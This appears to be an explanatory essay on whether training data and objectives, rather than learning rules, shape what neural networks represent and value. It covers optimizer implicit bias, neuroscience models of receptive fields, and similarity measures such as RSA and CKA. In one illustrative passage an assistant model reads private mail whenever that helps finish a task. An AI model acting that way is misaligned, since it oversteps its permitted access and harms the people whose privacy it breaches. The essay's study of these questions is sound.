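# Do data and objectives, rather than learning rules, determine what neural networks represent and value?

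## The claim, and the four things that shape a trained network

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that combines many simple units through connections of adjustable strength, called weights. A new network usually starts with small random weights and does nothing useful. Training changes the weights a little at a time until the outputs come close to what the designers want. Today's language models and image classifiers, as well as many computer models of the brain, acquire their abilities this way.

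A widespread view holds that differences in the abilities and habits of trained networks come mostly from the examples they learn from and the goal that training pursues, and very little from the procedure that adjusts their weights. If so, a brain and a machine with similar experience and goals could come to represent the world in similar ways, even though synapses and artificial weights change by quite different means. It would also follow that anyone who wants an AI system to care about the right things should look first at its training examples and at what training rewards, and can treat the weight-adjusting procedure as mainly a matter of computing cost. The view could be right about how networks represent the world but wrong about what they value.

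### The four ingredients

Suppose a network learns to name the object in a photograph. Its training data are the examples it learns from, in this case photographs labeled with the correct names. Its objective is the quantity that training raises or lowers. For this network, that is a measure of how badly it misnames objects; for a game-playing program, it might be the score. Its architecture is the arrangement of units and connections before training. Its learning rule is the procedure that uses an error, a reward or just the network's activity to change the weights.

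*The neuroconnectionist research programme* (Doerig, Sommers and colleagues, 2022) describes a network's architecture as defining the space of possible solutions, within which training settles the individual weights. Its example is convolutional networks, in which many units respond to the same feature at different places in an image, so a network that learns to detect an edge in one corner can detect it everywhere. The architecture therefore favours some solutions before training starts. This is an inductive bias, meaning anything that makes a learner prefer one solution over others that fit the data equally well. Architecture still leaves a great deal for training to settle. ResNet-50, a popular convolutional network, has over 23 million weights.

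This way of dividing up networks owes much to Richards and colleagues, who in *A deep learning framework for neuroscience* (2019) named objective functions, learning rules and architectures as the three components that engineers design, and urged neuroscientists to study the brain in the same terms. Marblestone, Wayne and Kording had already proposed in *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience* (2016) that the brain optimizes cost functions (objectives that training lowers) and that these differ between brain areas and over development. The fourth component is training data. Doerig and colleagues list datasets alongside objectives and learning rules, and hold that all of them strongly affect a network's behaviour and internal states.

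A learning rule has two parts, and experiments often vary only one of them. The first, credit assignment, works out how much each weight contributed to an error. Backpropagation, the standard method, does this exactly by passing errors backward through the network. The result is the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how steeply the objective would change if only that weight moved. The second part, the optimizer, uses the gradient to update the weights. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples and moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. Adam, now a default choice, also divides each weight's update by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. Shampoo also takes into account how the gradients of different weights vary together.

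*Neural Smithing*, a textbook by Reed and Marks (1999), points out that "back-propagation" refers both to a way of calculating derivatives and to a training algorithm that uses them, although other optimizers can use the same derivatives. These two jobs also aren't fully separate in principle. *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) argues that an optimizer, by reshaping the steps, also changes which weights end up responsible for which part of the error. The distinction is still useful because replacing backpropagation with something a synapse could do and replacing SGD with Adam both "change the learning rule", but a null result from one does not carry over to the other.

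### Representing and valuing

A representation is the pattern of activity that an input produces inside a network. When an image network receives a photograph of a dog, the units in its middle layers become active to different degrees, and that pattern is its representation of the photograph. The network's behavior also depends on its readout, the part that turns a representation into an output such as a choice or a score.

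A value is a stable disposition to favour some outcomes over others in action, which is different from knowing what people favour. A confidence trickster may understand his victim's hopes better than her own family does, and use that understanding to empty her bank account. Similarly, a language model could correctly report that most people think it wrong to read a stranger's letters, and then, as an assistant with access to a mailbox, read them whenever this helped to finish a task. Its answer to the moral question is evidence of what it knows, but evidence of its values has to come from how it acts in varied situations, including some in which the decent option means giving something up.

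The view that data come first has spread from abilities to values with little attention to this difference. Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms*, an essay on where AI breakthroughs come from, suggests that work on "dataset rather than algorithmic friendliness" might solve the problem of making AI friendly. That may be true, but it needs a separate argument. Predicting text full of human judgments may well require a network to represent what people care about. But knowledge of what someone would hate to lose is as useful for blackmailing them as for protecting them, so the need to predict the text does not determine which readout connects those representations to action.

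### Three strengths of the claim

The claim has several versions, and it is easy to defend one with evidence for another. All of them concern learning rules that improve the objective, since nobody doubts that a rule that fails to learn produces a different network.

In the strong form of the claim, only the data matter. jbetker (2023) argues in *The “it” in AI models is the dataset* that a model's behaviour follows from its dataset and "nothing else". Read literally, this means the objective doesn't matter either. Two networks are evidence against the claim if they learn from the same data but come to represent or value things differently because something else differed between them. Defenders usually add that the networks must be large enough and train for long enough, so they can reply that a network was too small or its training too short. The strongest evidence is therefore a difference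 that persists as networks grow and train for longer.

In the middle form, a more cautious version of the claim, the learning rule changes how quickly a network trains and how much computation that takes, but not the end point. Pascanu and colleagues, who reject this view, trace it to convex optimization, the mathematics of bowl-shaped problems. Every rule that keeps going downhill in a bowl reaches the same bottom, so the only interesting difference between rules is how soon they get there. To count as evidence against the middle form, an experiment must change the rule while keeping the data, objective, architecture and starting weights fixed. Both runs must reach the same value of the objective; otherwise a slow rule that stopped early could be mistaken for one with a different end point. The difference between the runs must also be larger than the difference between two runs of the same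 rule from different random starts, because such runs never agree completely.

In the weak form of the claim, the learning rule matters, but less than the data and the objective. Evidence against this would be a case where swapping one workable rule for another changed a network as much as swapping its data or its objective. But the size of each effect depends on which options are compared. Replacing photographs with television static changes everything a network learns, while replacing one half of a photograph collection with the other half changes hardly anything. So "less" means little until a study states which datasets, objectives and rules it compared, and the study's conclusion holds only for that range.

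### A model with two weights

The smallest case that shows when a learning rule matters has two weights and one example. The model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and for the input (1, 2) it must give 5. The objective is half the squared error, where the half simplifies the arithmetic. Every pair of weights on the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fits the example perfectly.

Gradient descent starting from (0, 0) changes each weight in proportion to the error times its input, so the second weight, whose input is twice as large, always moves twice as far as the first. With a step size of 0.1, the weights go to (0.5, 1), where the prediction is 2.5, then to (0.75, 1.5), where it is 3.75. The error halves at each step, and the weights converge to (1, 2).

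Another rule uses only the sign of each gradient and moves every weight by the same small amount, with steps that shrink towards the end. Both weights rise together, so the prediction is always three times their common value, and the rule stops at (5/3, 5/3). Both solutions give exactly 5 for (1, 2), but for a new input, (2, 1), the first predicts 4 and the second predicts 5.

The equal-step rule resembles optimizers used in practice. *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues, 2017) proves a lemma about three of them, Adam, AdaGrad and RMSProp. Let X be the table of inputs and y the list of targets. If some perfect fit is proportional to the signs of Xᵀy, which here means two equal positive weights, then all three optimizers end at that fit when they start from zero. This happens in the example because the second weight's gradient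 is always twice the first's, and Adam removes that factor of two by dividing each gradient by its own typical size. Gradient descent from zero instead ends at the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squared weights.

With a second example, in which the input (2, 1) must give 4, the weights must satisfy both w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 and 2w₁ + w₂ = 4, and only (1, 2) does. Gradient descent and the equal-step rule both end there, but the equal-step rule takes a less direct route. It moves along the diagonal until both weights are near 1.44, then the first falls back to 1 while the second rises to 2. The rule still affects the path and how long training takes, but no longer the final weights. If the new target had been 5, both rules would have ended at (5/3, 5/3).

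More examples narrow the set of perfect fits only if they add new constraints. The example (2, 4) → 10 is the old one doubled, and a million such multiples would leave the line of perfect fits unchanged. The objective or the architecture can also single out one solution. If the objective includes a very small penalty on the sum of squared weights, there is one best solution, very close to (1, 2), whichever learning rule finds it. If the architecture has a single weight that both inputs share, the only perfect fit is a weight of 5/3.

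When the data and objective leave more than one solution open within a given architecture, the solution is underdetermined. A learning rule can make a lasting difference only in this case. The one-example problem is convex, but the middle form still fails on it because the error surface is a trough with a flat floor rather than a bowl with one lowest point. The middle form needs a single solution, or at least solutions that do not differ in any way that matters, and convexity alone does not guarantee that.

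The starting point can also settle an open choice. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) shows that on linear problems of this kind, gradient descent ends at the perfect fit nearest its starting point, whatever its step size. If it starts at (3, 0) instead of (0, 0), it ends at (3.4, 0.8), which predicts 7.6 for the input (2, 1). For some other rules, the step size also changes the end point. The paper shows this for natural gradient descent, which rescales the gradient by a local measure of distance, on almost the same problem, with the input (1, 2) and a target of 1.

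The gap between 4 and 5 is harmless, but Wilson and colleagues constructed a case in which the choice of optimizer determines whether the model classifies new examples correctly. Each example belongs to a plus class or a minus class. Its first feature equals its class, its next two features are always 1, and it has a few further features that no other example shares. Only the first feature helps with new examples. Every optimizer fits the training examples perfectly. The adaptive optimizers, however, give the first three features equal weight, so the two constant features outweigh the informative one on new minus examples, and the model classifies every new example as plus. Gradient descent classifies every new example correctly, provided there are more than a third as many plus examples as minus examples.

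### How much real networks leave open

Real networks have far more than two weights, and often more weights than training examples, so many settings of the weights can fit the training data. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) tested whether these settings differ in ways that matter. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many predictors that do equally well on fresh data of the same kind as the training data. They kept the model and data fixed, varied details such as the random seed, and stress-tested the resulting networks on inputs of a different kind. Networks with the same ordinary test score performed differently on the stress tests in every application they tried, including medical imaging and language processing.

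This is evidence against the strong form of the claim, since the data were the same throughout. It is weaker evidence about learning rules, because a random seed changes things like the starting weights and the order of the examples, but not the rule. It does show that factors other than the data can affect the result, and it gives a baseline of run-to-run variation that any difference between rules must exceed.

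Pascanu and colleagues compared learning rules directly in a small experiment. They trained a network with one hidden layer on three scrambled versions of a set of handwritten digits, one after another, using SGD, AdamW (a variant of Adam) or Shampoo, from the same starting weights. The Shampoo network represented the digits in fewer dimensions and forgot less of the earlier versions. Pascanu and colleagues present such cases more as thought experiments than as a new method, and a network this small can't settle what happens in large ones. Wilson and colleagues reported that on four image and language tasks, adaptive optimizers did worse on new data than non-adaptive ones, even where their training error was as low or lower. However, they tuned only the step size and its decay and left the other settings at their defaults, so part of that gap may come from tuning.

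Ordinary test scores can miss such differences altogether. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) covers financial time series, where the signal is weak and many functions come close to the best achievable error. The choice of optimizer decides which of these functions a network learns, even when the test errors are statistically indistinguishable. A very large body of text should constrain a model far better than price histories do, at least about how people write. It may constrain the model much less about how to act in a situation that nobody has written about.

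## 1988 to 2011: early networks in which different rules gave the same receptive fields

The idea that learning rules matter little developed in neuroscience, well before anyone applied it to large AI systems. Neuroscientists knew much more about how neurons respond than about how they learn. In the late 1980s, some began training small networks on a task that a particular brain area seemed to perform, then checking whether the trained units responded like the neurons there.

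Studies of these early networks usually compared receptive fields. A visual neuron's receptive field is the part of the visual field where a stimulus changes the neuron's firing, together with the pattern that excites it most there. One neuron may respond to a spot of light anywhere in a large patch to the lower right of where the animal is looking, and another only to a thin vertical edge in one place. Units in artificial networks also have receptive fields, which researchers can map by presenting many stimuli and recording each unit's activity.

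### Finding a target with moving eyes

Whenever the eyes move, the image of a still object shifts across the retina. To reach for the object, the brain must add the image's position on the retina to the direction of gaze. If the image falls 20 degrees right of centre while the eyes point 10 degrees left, the object is 10 degrees right of straight ahead. People and monkeys with damage to the posterior parietal cortex cannot reach accurately for things they can see, so this region was a likely place for this calculation.

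Andersen and Zipser (1988), in *The role of the posterior parietal cortex in coordinate transformations*, described recordings from area 7a, part of that cortex, in monkeys whose heads stayed still. Each monkey looked at nine points on a screen in turn, while a light always flashed at the same place on its retina. Many neurons fired more strongly for some gaze directions than for others, and a plot of firing against gaze direction was often roughly a tilted plane. Neuroscientists call such a plot a gain field, because gaze turns the response up or down without moving the receptive field. No single neuron signalled the light's position relative to the head for all gaze directions, and only the whole population carried that information.

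The two researchers then trained a network to do the sum. It had a 10 by 10 grid of retinal inputs, four inputs for eye position, a "hidden" layer (nine units in the simulations they plotted) and a few output units for the target's position relative to the head. Backpropagation adjusted the weights from random starting values. Within about 1,000 trials, the error was smaller than the distance between neighbouring retinal inputs. The objective did not specify how the hidden units should do the sum, yet they developed large, irregular receptive fields that stayed fixed on the retina, and their gain fields were roughly planar. Zipser had not expected this result, and estimated that the hidden units could account for about half the neurons in the area. The network never produced the peaked gain fields that 22% of the recorded neurons had.

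Part of the resemblance comes from the architecture. Each hidden unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes the total through an S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e^(−total)). If a unit's total is −4 with no light and the light adds 2, its activity rises from 0.018 to 0.119, a response of 0.10. If a change of gaze adds 1 to the total, the same light raises the activity from 0.047 to 0.269, a response of 0.22. On the lower part of the curve, adding a gaze signal to the total therefore looks like multiplying the response to light. Any learning rule that gives a unit suitable weights for both retinal and eye-position inputs will produce something like a gain field.

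In *The Back Propagation Technique For Modeling Cortical Computation* (Zipser, 1989), the hidden units' gain fields depended strongly on the training target. Two versions of the target required the same information. In one, each output's activity had to rise steadily with the position of the light. In the other, each output had to respond most strongly to one preferred position. After the background firing was subtracted, 78% of the hidden units had planar or steadily sloping gain fields in the first version but only 36% in the second, compared with 55% of the neurons. Some of the resemblance to neurons did not come from training. Three of the most complex receptive fields that Zipser compared with those of neurons came from untrained units, and later studies routinely use networks with random, untrained weights as a baseline.

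### A reward in place of an error signal

Backpropagation sends each hidden unit its own error signal, and neuroscientists doubted that synapses receive anything like it. In *AR-P learning applied to a network model of cortical area 7a*, Mazzoni, Andersen and Jordan (1990) tested whether the area 7a result depended on backpropagation by training a similar network on the same task with a reward-based rule. Each hidden unit fired with a probability that depended on its inputs. After each attempt, every connection received the same reward r, a number between 0 and 1 that rose as the output error fell.

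For a connection that carries an input s to a unit with firing probability p and actual output x (1 if it fired, 0 if not), the weight change is

Δw = ρ[r(x − p)s + λ(1 − r)(1 − x − p)s].

Here ρ sets the step size, and λ, typically 0.01, keeps the second (penalty) term small, so most of the learning comes from the first term. Suppose a unit fires one time in five, and the reward averages 0.9 when it fires and 0.4 when it does not. With an input of 1, the term r(x − p)s averages 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 when the unit fires and 0.4 × (−0.2) = −0.08 when it does not. Over many attempts the average is 0.08, which equals the slope of the average reward with respect to that weight. The rule therefore climbs the gradient on average by trial and error, without computing it.

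The reward-trained network's error fluctuated more from trial to trial than the backpropagation network's, but both networks took about as long to learn and their errors approached zero. Mazzoni and colleagues plotted four hidden units beside four neurons and judged that the units' gain fields and receptive fields resembled the neurons' about as closely as those from backpropagation did. They could copy the weights from one kind of network into the other with hardly any loss of accuracy on a given training pattern, although the individual weights differed between the two.

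They concluded in 1990 that the details of how a learning procedure works are computationally unimportant. The journal version, *A more biologically plausible learning rule for neural networks* (1991), claims only that a network does not need backpropagation to acquire biologically interesting properties. The experiment supports this narrower claim well, but the 1990 conclusion goes too far, because both rules follow the gradient of nearly the same quantity and differ only in whether they compute it exactly or estimate it using noise. The experiment cannot show what a rule with a systematic bias towards certain solutions would have done.

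### Edges in natural images

The next results concerned the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. Its simple cells respond to edges or bars of a particular width, orientation and location. The networks in these studies learned without correct answers, using objectives that defined a good internal code for photographs.

In 1996 Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, proposed that the visual cortex describes each scene with few active neurons out of many. Their model builds a small patch I of a photograph by adding up features φᵢ, each multiplied by a coefficient aᵢ, and training lowers

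E = Σ (I − Σᵢ aᵢφᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ/σ).

The first sum runs over the pixels and measures how badly the features reconstruct the patch. The second penalizes spreading the reconstruction over many features. With S(x) = log(1 + x²) and σ = 1, coefficients of 2 and 0 give a penalty of 1.61, while two coefficients of 1.41, which have the same sum of squares, give 2.20. For each patch, the model finds the coefficients that minimize the total, then moves the features a small step down the gradient. After about 400,000 presentations of patches from ten photographs of natural surroundings, most of the 192 features had become short, oriented edges. Their average ratio of length to width was 1.3, compared with about 2 for the receptive fields of simple cells.

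A comparison with principal components analysis shows why training on photographs leads to edge-like receptive fields. This older method finds the patterns that account for most of the variation in a set of images, using only correlations between pairs of pixels. A photograph is a sum of waves, and an edge is a place where the crests of many waves line up. Shifting every wave by a random amount removes the edges and leaves a cloudy texture, but the pairwise correlations stay the same. Olshausen and Field found that principal components analysis gives patterns that look the same for both kinds of image, so it can't be responding to the edges.

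Sparse coding favors features that are nearly silent most of the time and very active now and then. An edge-shaped feature behaves this way because most small patches of a scene show a fairly even surface and a few contain a strong edge. A wave that stretches across the whole patch responds a little to almost everything. Olshausen and Field also trained the model on artificial images made of scattered single pixels, gratings, or short striped patches, and each time it recovered the elements they had used to make the images. The objective and learning rule stayed the same in these tests, so the differences in features came from the data.

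The choice of objective mattered as well. Several earlier models used linear Hebbian rules, which strengthen a connection when the units at both ends are active together. Olshausen and Field (1996) pointed out in a second paper that these rules carry out principal components analysis and fail to give a full set of fields resembling those of simple cells. Another method produced edges from the same kind of photographs. The Hebbian rules failed because of what they optimize, although the two methods also differed in their learning rules.

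Bell and Sejnowski (1997), in *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters*, instead looked for filters whose outputs are statistically independent, so that the output of one gives no information about the others. They trained 144 filters on 17,595 patches from four natural scenes, using a rule that maximizes the information in the outputs after an S-shaped function squashes them. Most of the filters became oriented edges that resembled Olshausen and Field's, and training from random weights gave qualitatively the same result.

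Their paper also shows that a weaker objective, requiring only uncorrelated outputs, does not determine the filters. If one set of filters gives uncorrelated outputs of equal variance, any rotation of that set does too, so infinitely many sets satisfy the objective equally well. Principal components, which spread across the whole patch, are one solution, and small spots about one pixel wide are another. Requiring independent outputs is stricter, and for natural scenes it produces edge filters. Zipser had found similar underdetermination when he trained a network with two hidden units to reproduce spots of light. The two units formed the same kind of coordinate system from each random start, but its angle varied unpredictably.

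The two edge-finding models used different algorithms, but they had nearly the same objective and were trained on similar photographs, so their agreement is less independent than it looks. Olshausen and Field noted that their sparseness penalty can also be read as a probabilistic assumption that the coefficients are independent and usually close to zero. Bell and Sejnowski's method also seeks independent outputs, and it works for sources that are mostly near zero with occasional large values.

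### Animals reared in altered surroundings

*Unsupervised learning models of primary cortical receptive fields and receptive field plasticity* (Saxe, Bhand and colleagues, 2011) extended the comparison to five algorithms. These were sparse coding, independent components analysis, K-means clustering, which assigns each input to its nearest prototype, a restricted Boltzmann machine, which models the probability of its inputs, and a sparse autoencoder, which reconstructs its input through a layer of mostly inactive units. Trained on outdoor photographs, all five learned oriented edges over a broad range of settings. The statistics of the learned features generally agreed with recordings from macaques, except in how fine the detail was that they responded to most strongly. None of the five learned the simplest receptive fields found in the animals, which are blobs with a single excitatory region.

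They then changed the data. In an earlier experiment, kittens had worn goggles from the third week of life that passed contours of almost only one orientation, and their visual cortex came to have far too many neurons for that orientation. Saxe and colleagues filtered photographs to imitate the goggles and mixed in ordinary ones, since the kittens had some normal experience. All five algorithms learned too many features of the goggle orientation. The algorithms also followed the animals in other senses:

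- In rats raised with a pulsing tone, the auditory cortex gave extra space to that frequency. After training on natural sounds and speech with such a tone added, all five algorithms did the same.
- After surgeons had joined two fingers of adult owl monkeys, many neurons responded to touch on both. Saxe and colleagues had volunteers in gloves with two fused fingers grasp powdered objects, and used the powder marks as training data. All five algorithms learned features that covered both fingers, though usually with a gap at the seam that the monkeys' receptive fields lacked.

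These experiments are good evidence that data matter, because experience shifted the receptive fields in the same direction in the animals and the models. Saxe and colleagues cite similar evidence from surgery on ferrets, which involved no model. When surgeons rerouted signals from the eyes to the auditory cortex, neurons there came to respond to oriented edges, although the layout of preferred orientations across the cortex was coarser than in normal visual cortex.

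The evidence that the algorithms are interchangeable is weaker. Saxe and colleagues trained about 60,000 models and reported the settings of each algorithm that best fitted the animal data for each sense. This selection pushes all five algorithms towards the same target and can hide differences between them. When the team chose settings on one sense and tested them on the other two, the fits were slightly worse but showed the same pattern. All five algorithms are also designed to find a sparse code that preserves information about the input, and Saxe and colleagues attribute the similar results to this shared aim.

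### What the comparisons could have missed

Among these studies, only the area 7a experiments come close to changing the learning rule alone. Even there, Mazzoni and colleagues also used stochastic units and different inputs from Andersen and Zipser's. The vision studies changed the algorithm and the objective together. They show that several ways of seeking a sparse or independent code produce edge-detecting receptive fields, but they can't show how much the rule would matter under an objective that constrained the solution less.

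Comparing receptive fields is also a coarse test. Two sets of units can both look like neurons and still differ a good deal from each other, and comparing plots by eye catches only large differences. Saxe and colleagues measured the fields, but they scored each algorithm by its distance from the animal data, and two algorithms with the same score can still differ from each other. Finer comparisons do reveal differences between models. In *A Sparse Coding Model with Synaptically Local Plasticity and Spiking Neurons*, Zylberberg, Murphy and DeWeese (2011) reported that a network of spiking units, whose synapses used only local information, predicted the full range of simple-cell shapes when trained on natural images. Their model differed from the other five in its units as well as its rule, so the improvement may not come from the rule. It does show that a synapse-like rule can do at least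 as well as the other five on this task, and later work on rules such as feedback alignment pursued this result in networks trained on harder problems.

These results are also limited by the small size of the problems. The models of vision learned a single layer of features from patches no more than 16 pixels wide, and the area 7a networks learned to add two angles. Such tasks have few good solutions, so they are a weak test of whether the learning rule matters.

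## From 2008: how the similarity of two networks is measured, and what a high score shows

Researchers can't compare two networks one unit at a time, because hidden units have no natural order. Swapping two of them, along with all their connections, doesn't change what the network computes. Two networks may also spread the same information over different numbers of units. The early studies avoided this problem by printing a few units beside a few neurons. Later methods present the same stimuli to both systems, record the whole pattern of activity for each stimulus, and reduce the comparison to a single number. That number is usually the evidence for claims that two learning rules lead to the same representation.

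### Distances between stimuli

Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini introduced representational similarity analysis (RSA) in 2008. *The topology of representational geometry* reports that other works have cited their paper more than 3,300 times. In *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) describe RSA as characterizing a system by the distances between its responses. A researcher records one system's response to each stimulus, measures the distance between the responses to every pair of stimuli, and enters the distances in a table. The researcher does the same for the second system, then correlates the two tables. The correlation is usually by rank, so the score depends only on how similar the order of the pairs, from closest to farthest, is in the two tables.

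The tables don't refer to individual units, so the two systems need to share only the stimuli. *Representational maps in the brain* recounts an early and influential application, which compared brain scans of people with recordings from single neurons in monkeys that had also looked at pictures of animate and inanimate objects.

Suppose system A puts a dog and a wolf at distance 1, the dog and a car at 4, and the wolf and the car at 5, while system B puts the same pairs at 2, 6 and 7. Both systems rank the pairs in the same order, so the rank correlation is 1, the highest possible. The ordinary correlation is 0.999. But A may sort by kind, with the animals at one end and the car at the other, while B sorts mostly by size, with the dog a Great Dane that is larger than the wolf. Three pairs can be ranked in only six orders, so two unrelated systems would get a perfect rank correlation about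 one time in six.

An RSA score stays the same if the units are reordered, the activity patterns are rotated (which mixes the units but keeps all the distances), or the overall scale changes. The score from the rank version also stays the same under uneven stretching, as long as the distances keep their order. According to *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, when the noise is equally strong in every direction, the table of distances captures what any linear readout (a weighted sum of the units) could extract. It doesn't show which weighted sum the system uses, so neither RSA nor any other measure based only on activity can reveal the system's goals.

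### Predicting one system from the other

Linear prediction fits each unit of one system as a weighted sum of the other system's units. The score is the share of the first system's total variance that the fitted sums explain. Neuroscientists often use this method to judge how well a network models recorded neurons.

*Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) points out that the score depends on which representation predicts the other. Suppose Y encodes colour and size equally strongly and X encodes only colour. Y then predicts X perfectly, but X explains only half of Y's variance. So a high score in one direction may show only that the predictor contains the target's information along with much else.

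The linear prediction score also doesn't depend on how strongly the predictor, Y, encodes a feature. If colour accounts for a thousandth of Y's variance, the fit uses larger weights to compensate. More generally, any invertible linear transformation of Y leaves the score unchanged. How strongly the target, X, encodes a feature does matter, because a feature with little variance in X adds little to the total variance to be explained.

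### Centered kernel alignment

In 2019, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues proposed a measure between these two in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. Let X and Y be tables of activity with one row per stimulus and one column per unit, after subtracting each unit's average. Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ means the square root of the sum of the squared entries. To get the numerator, multiply the activities of one unit from each system, add the products over all stimuli, square the result, and sum over all pairs of units. The denominator scales the score to lie between 0 and 1. Kornblith and colleagues show that the same number comes from comparing two tables of similarities between stimuli, which makes CKA a close relative of RSA. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025)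 explains it as the cosine of the angle between those tables, and *System identification of neural systems* (2023) notes that under certain conditions the two methods coincide.

Like RSA, CKA ignores rotations and overall scale. Unlike linear prediction, it is sensitive to the relative strength of features in both systems. Kornblith and colleagues wanted this sensitivity because networks from different random starts develop similar large components, and because gradient descent responds to the scale of its inputs. But strong features can dominate the score. Suppose two systems both encode colour with variance 10, while the first also encodes shape and the second texture, each with variance 1. If the three features are uncorrelated across the stimuli, CKA is (10 × 10)/(10² + 1²), or 0.99, although each system has a feature the other lacks. Linear prediction gives 10/11, or 0.91. If all the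 features had the same variance, both scores would be 0.5.

Kornblith and colleagues tested the measures on ten copies of a small image network, trained from different random starts on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. They used each measure to match every layer of one copy to the most similar layer of another, which should be the layer at the same depth. CKA matched the correct layers 99.3% of the time and linear prediction 45.4%. Wider networks had more similar representations. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, had similar early layers but dissimilar later ones, so the training data affected the scores mostly in the later layers. In the second-to-last layer, two copies shared about ten dimensions, one for each class, so much of the agreement there probably comes from the labels.

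### Overlap of nearest neighbours

The last kind of measure compares only each stimulus's nearest neighbors. For every stimulus, a researcher lists the k closest others in each system and calculates how much the two lists overlap. The Jaccard version divides the number of stimuli on both lists by the number on at least one. The score is the average over all stimuli.

This ignores everything beyond the neighbourhood. Two systems can both place other dogs nearest to a poodle but differ on whether dogs as a group are closer to cats or to cars. Huh and colleagues combined the idea with CKA in 2024. In the formula given in *RL's Razor* (2025), the sums in CKA include a pair of stimuli only if each is among the other's k nearest neighbours in both systems. If every pair qualifies, the result is ordinary CKA.

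### How a strong feature hides a weak one

CKA's steep weighting is a problem because networks don't encode features in proportion to their importance. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) showed this in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*. They trained four-layer networks to report two unrelated facts about lists of 32 binary inputs. The easy one was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The remaining 27 inputs were noise. The networks reached perfect accuracy on both tasks with new lists, so both facts had to be present in the layer just before the output.

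The easy fact explained over 50% of the variance in that layer and the hard one about 5%, according to *Representation Biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which presents the work to neuroscientists. RSA scores were therefore misleading about which networks had the same abilities. Networks that had learned both tasks looked very similar to networks that had learned only the easy one, and very different from networks that had learned only the hard one. Networks that had learned only the hard task didn't look particularly similar to one another.

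Learning order explained part of the gap, which narrowed when Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard task first. The rest comes from the task itself, because a network can work out whether a sum is odd in several ways, and each produces a different pattern of activity. The gap disappeared when they trained the hard task first and also counted every combination of its four inputs.

This complicates any comparison of learning rules. The bias towards easy features appeared with several architectures and optimizers, but some combinations of architecture, optimizer and task shifted or even reversed it. Two optimizers could therefore produce networks with the same abilities but quite different similarity scores, because of a real difference in how strongly they encode a feature. Lampinen and colleagues also describe an extreme case, homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with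 encrypted data. The result is correct even though the distances between the encrypted patterns may give no information about the calculation.

### Stimuli in which two features go together

In the example with the dog, the wolf and the car, RSA can't separate kind from size because the only vehicle is also the largest object. Adding an elephant separates the two. Suppose system A, which sorts by kind, puts the elephant at distance 2 from the wolf, 3 from the dog and 7 from the car. System B, which sorts by size, puts it at 3 from the car, 8 from the dog and 9 from the wolf. The rank correlation over all six pairs drops from 1 to −0.09. With one neighbour each, the nearest-neighbour overlap drops from 1 to 0.5, because the car and the elephant have different nearest neighbours in the two systems.

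Such coincidences are common in photographs, since animals tend to stand on grass and cars on roads. In *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2024) used simulations to show that two systems that classify objects differently can easily reach a high RSA score. They offer this as an explanation for why networks score well as models of the visual cortex yet fail to reproduce the results of most psychological experiments on vision. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (2026) adds symmetries among the stimuli to the possible confounds.

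Researchers working with brain data first have to estimate the response to each stimulus from noisy scans. Cai, Schuck and colleagues (2019) showed in *Representational structure or task structure?* that the most common way of doing this adds structure to the similarity table that isn't in the brain's responses, and they proposed a method that reduces this error.

### High scores by chance

Some measures give high scores to unrelated systems. In linear prediction, the clearest case, p units of pure noise still explain on average p/(n − 1) of the variance over the n stimuli used for the fit. Fifty such units explain on average half the variance over 101 stimuli, and a hundred explain all of it. Kornblith and colleagues proved more generally that any measure unaffected by invertible linear transformations gives the same score to every representation with at least as many units as stimuli, provided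 no stimulus's pattern is a linear combination of the others. The usual remedy is to fit the weights on some stimuli and compute the score on others.

CKA has a similar weakness. If two unrelated systems each have p units, all with independent noise of the same strength, their expected score over n stimuli is roughly p/(n + p). With 1,000 units, that is 0.91 for 100 stimuli and 0.09 for 10,000. Random patterns in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so in both tables each stimulus resembles only itself. CKA includes these self-similarities, which makes the two tables match. Unbiased versions of CKA correct for this. RSA leaves out the self-comparisons, so its average score for unrelated systems is close to zero, although individual scores can be far from that average when there are few stimuli.

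The inflation is smaller for real activity than for noise, because real activity has fewer effective dimensions, but it doesn't vanish quickly as the sample grows. Williams and colleagues measured the distance between layers of two image networks with a method that ignores rotations. The estimated distance was still growing when they had used all 10,000 test images, so a smaller sample would have made the networks look more alike than they are. The same effect prompted a 2026 recalibration of the evidence that vision and language models converge.

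### Measures that disagree

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, 2021) asked which similarity measures respond to changes that affect what a network can do. They removed components of the representation in BERT, a language model, step by step, starting with those that carried the least variance. After each step, they tested how well a simple readout could still tell positive sentences from negative ones. They counted a change as detectable once it exceeded the distance between two BERT models that differed only in their random seeds.

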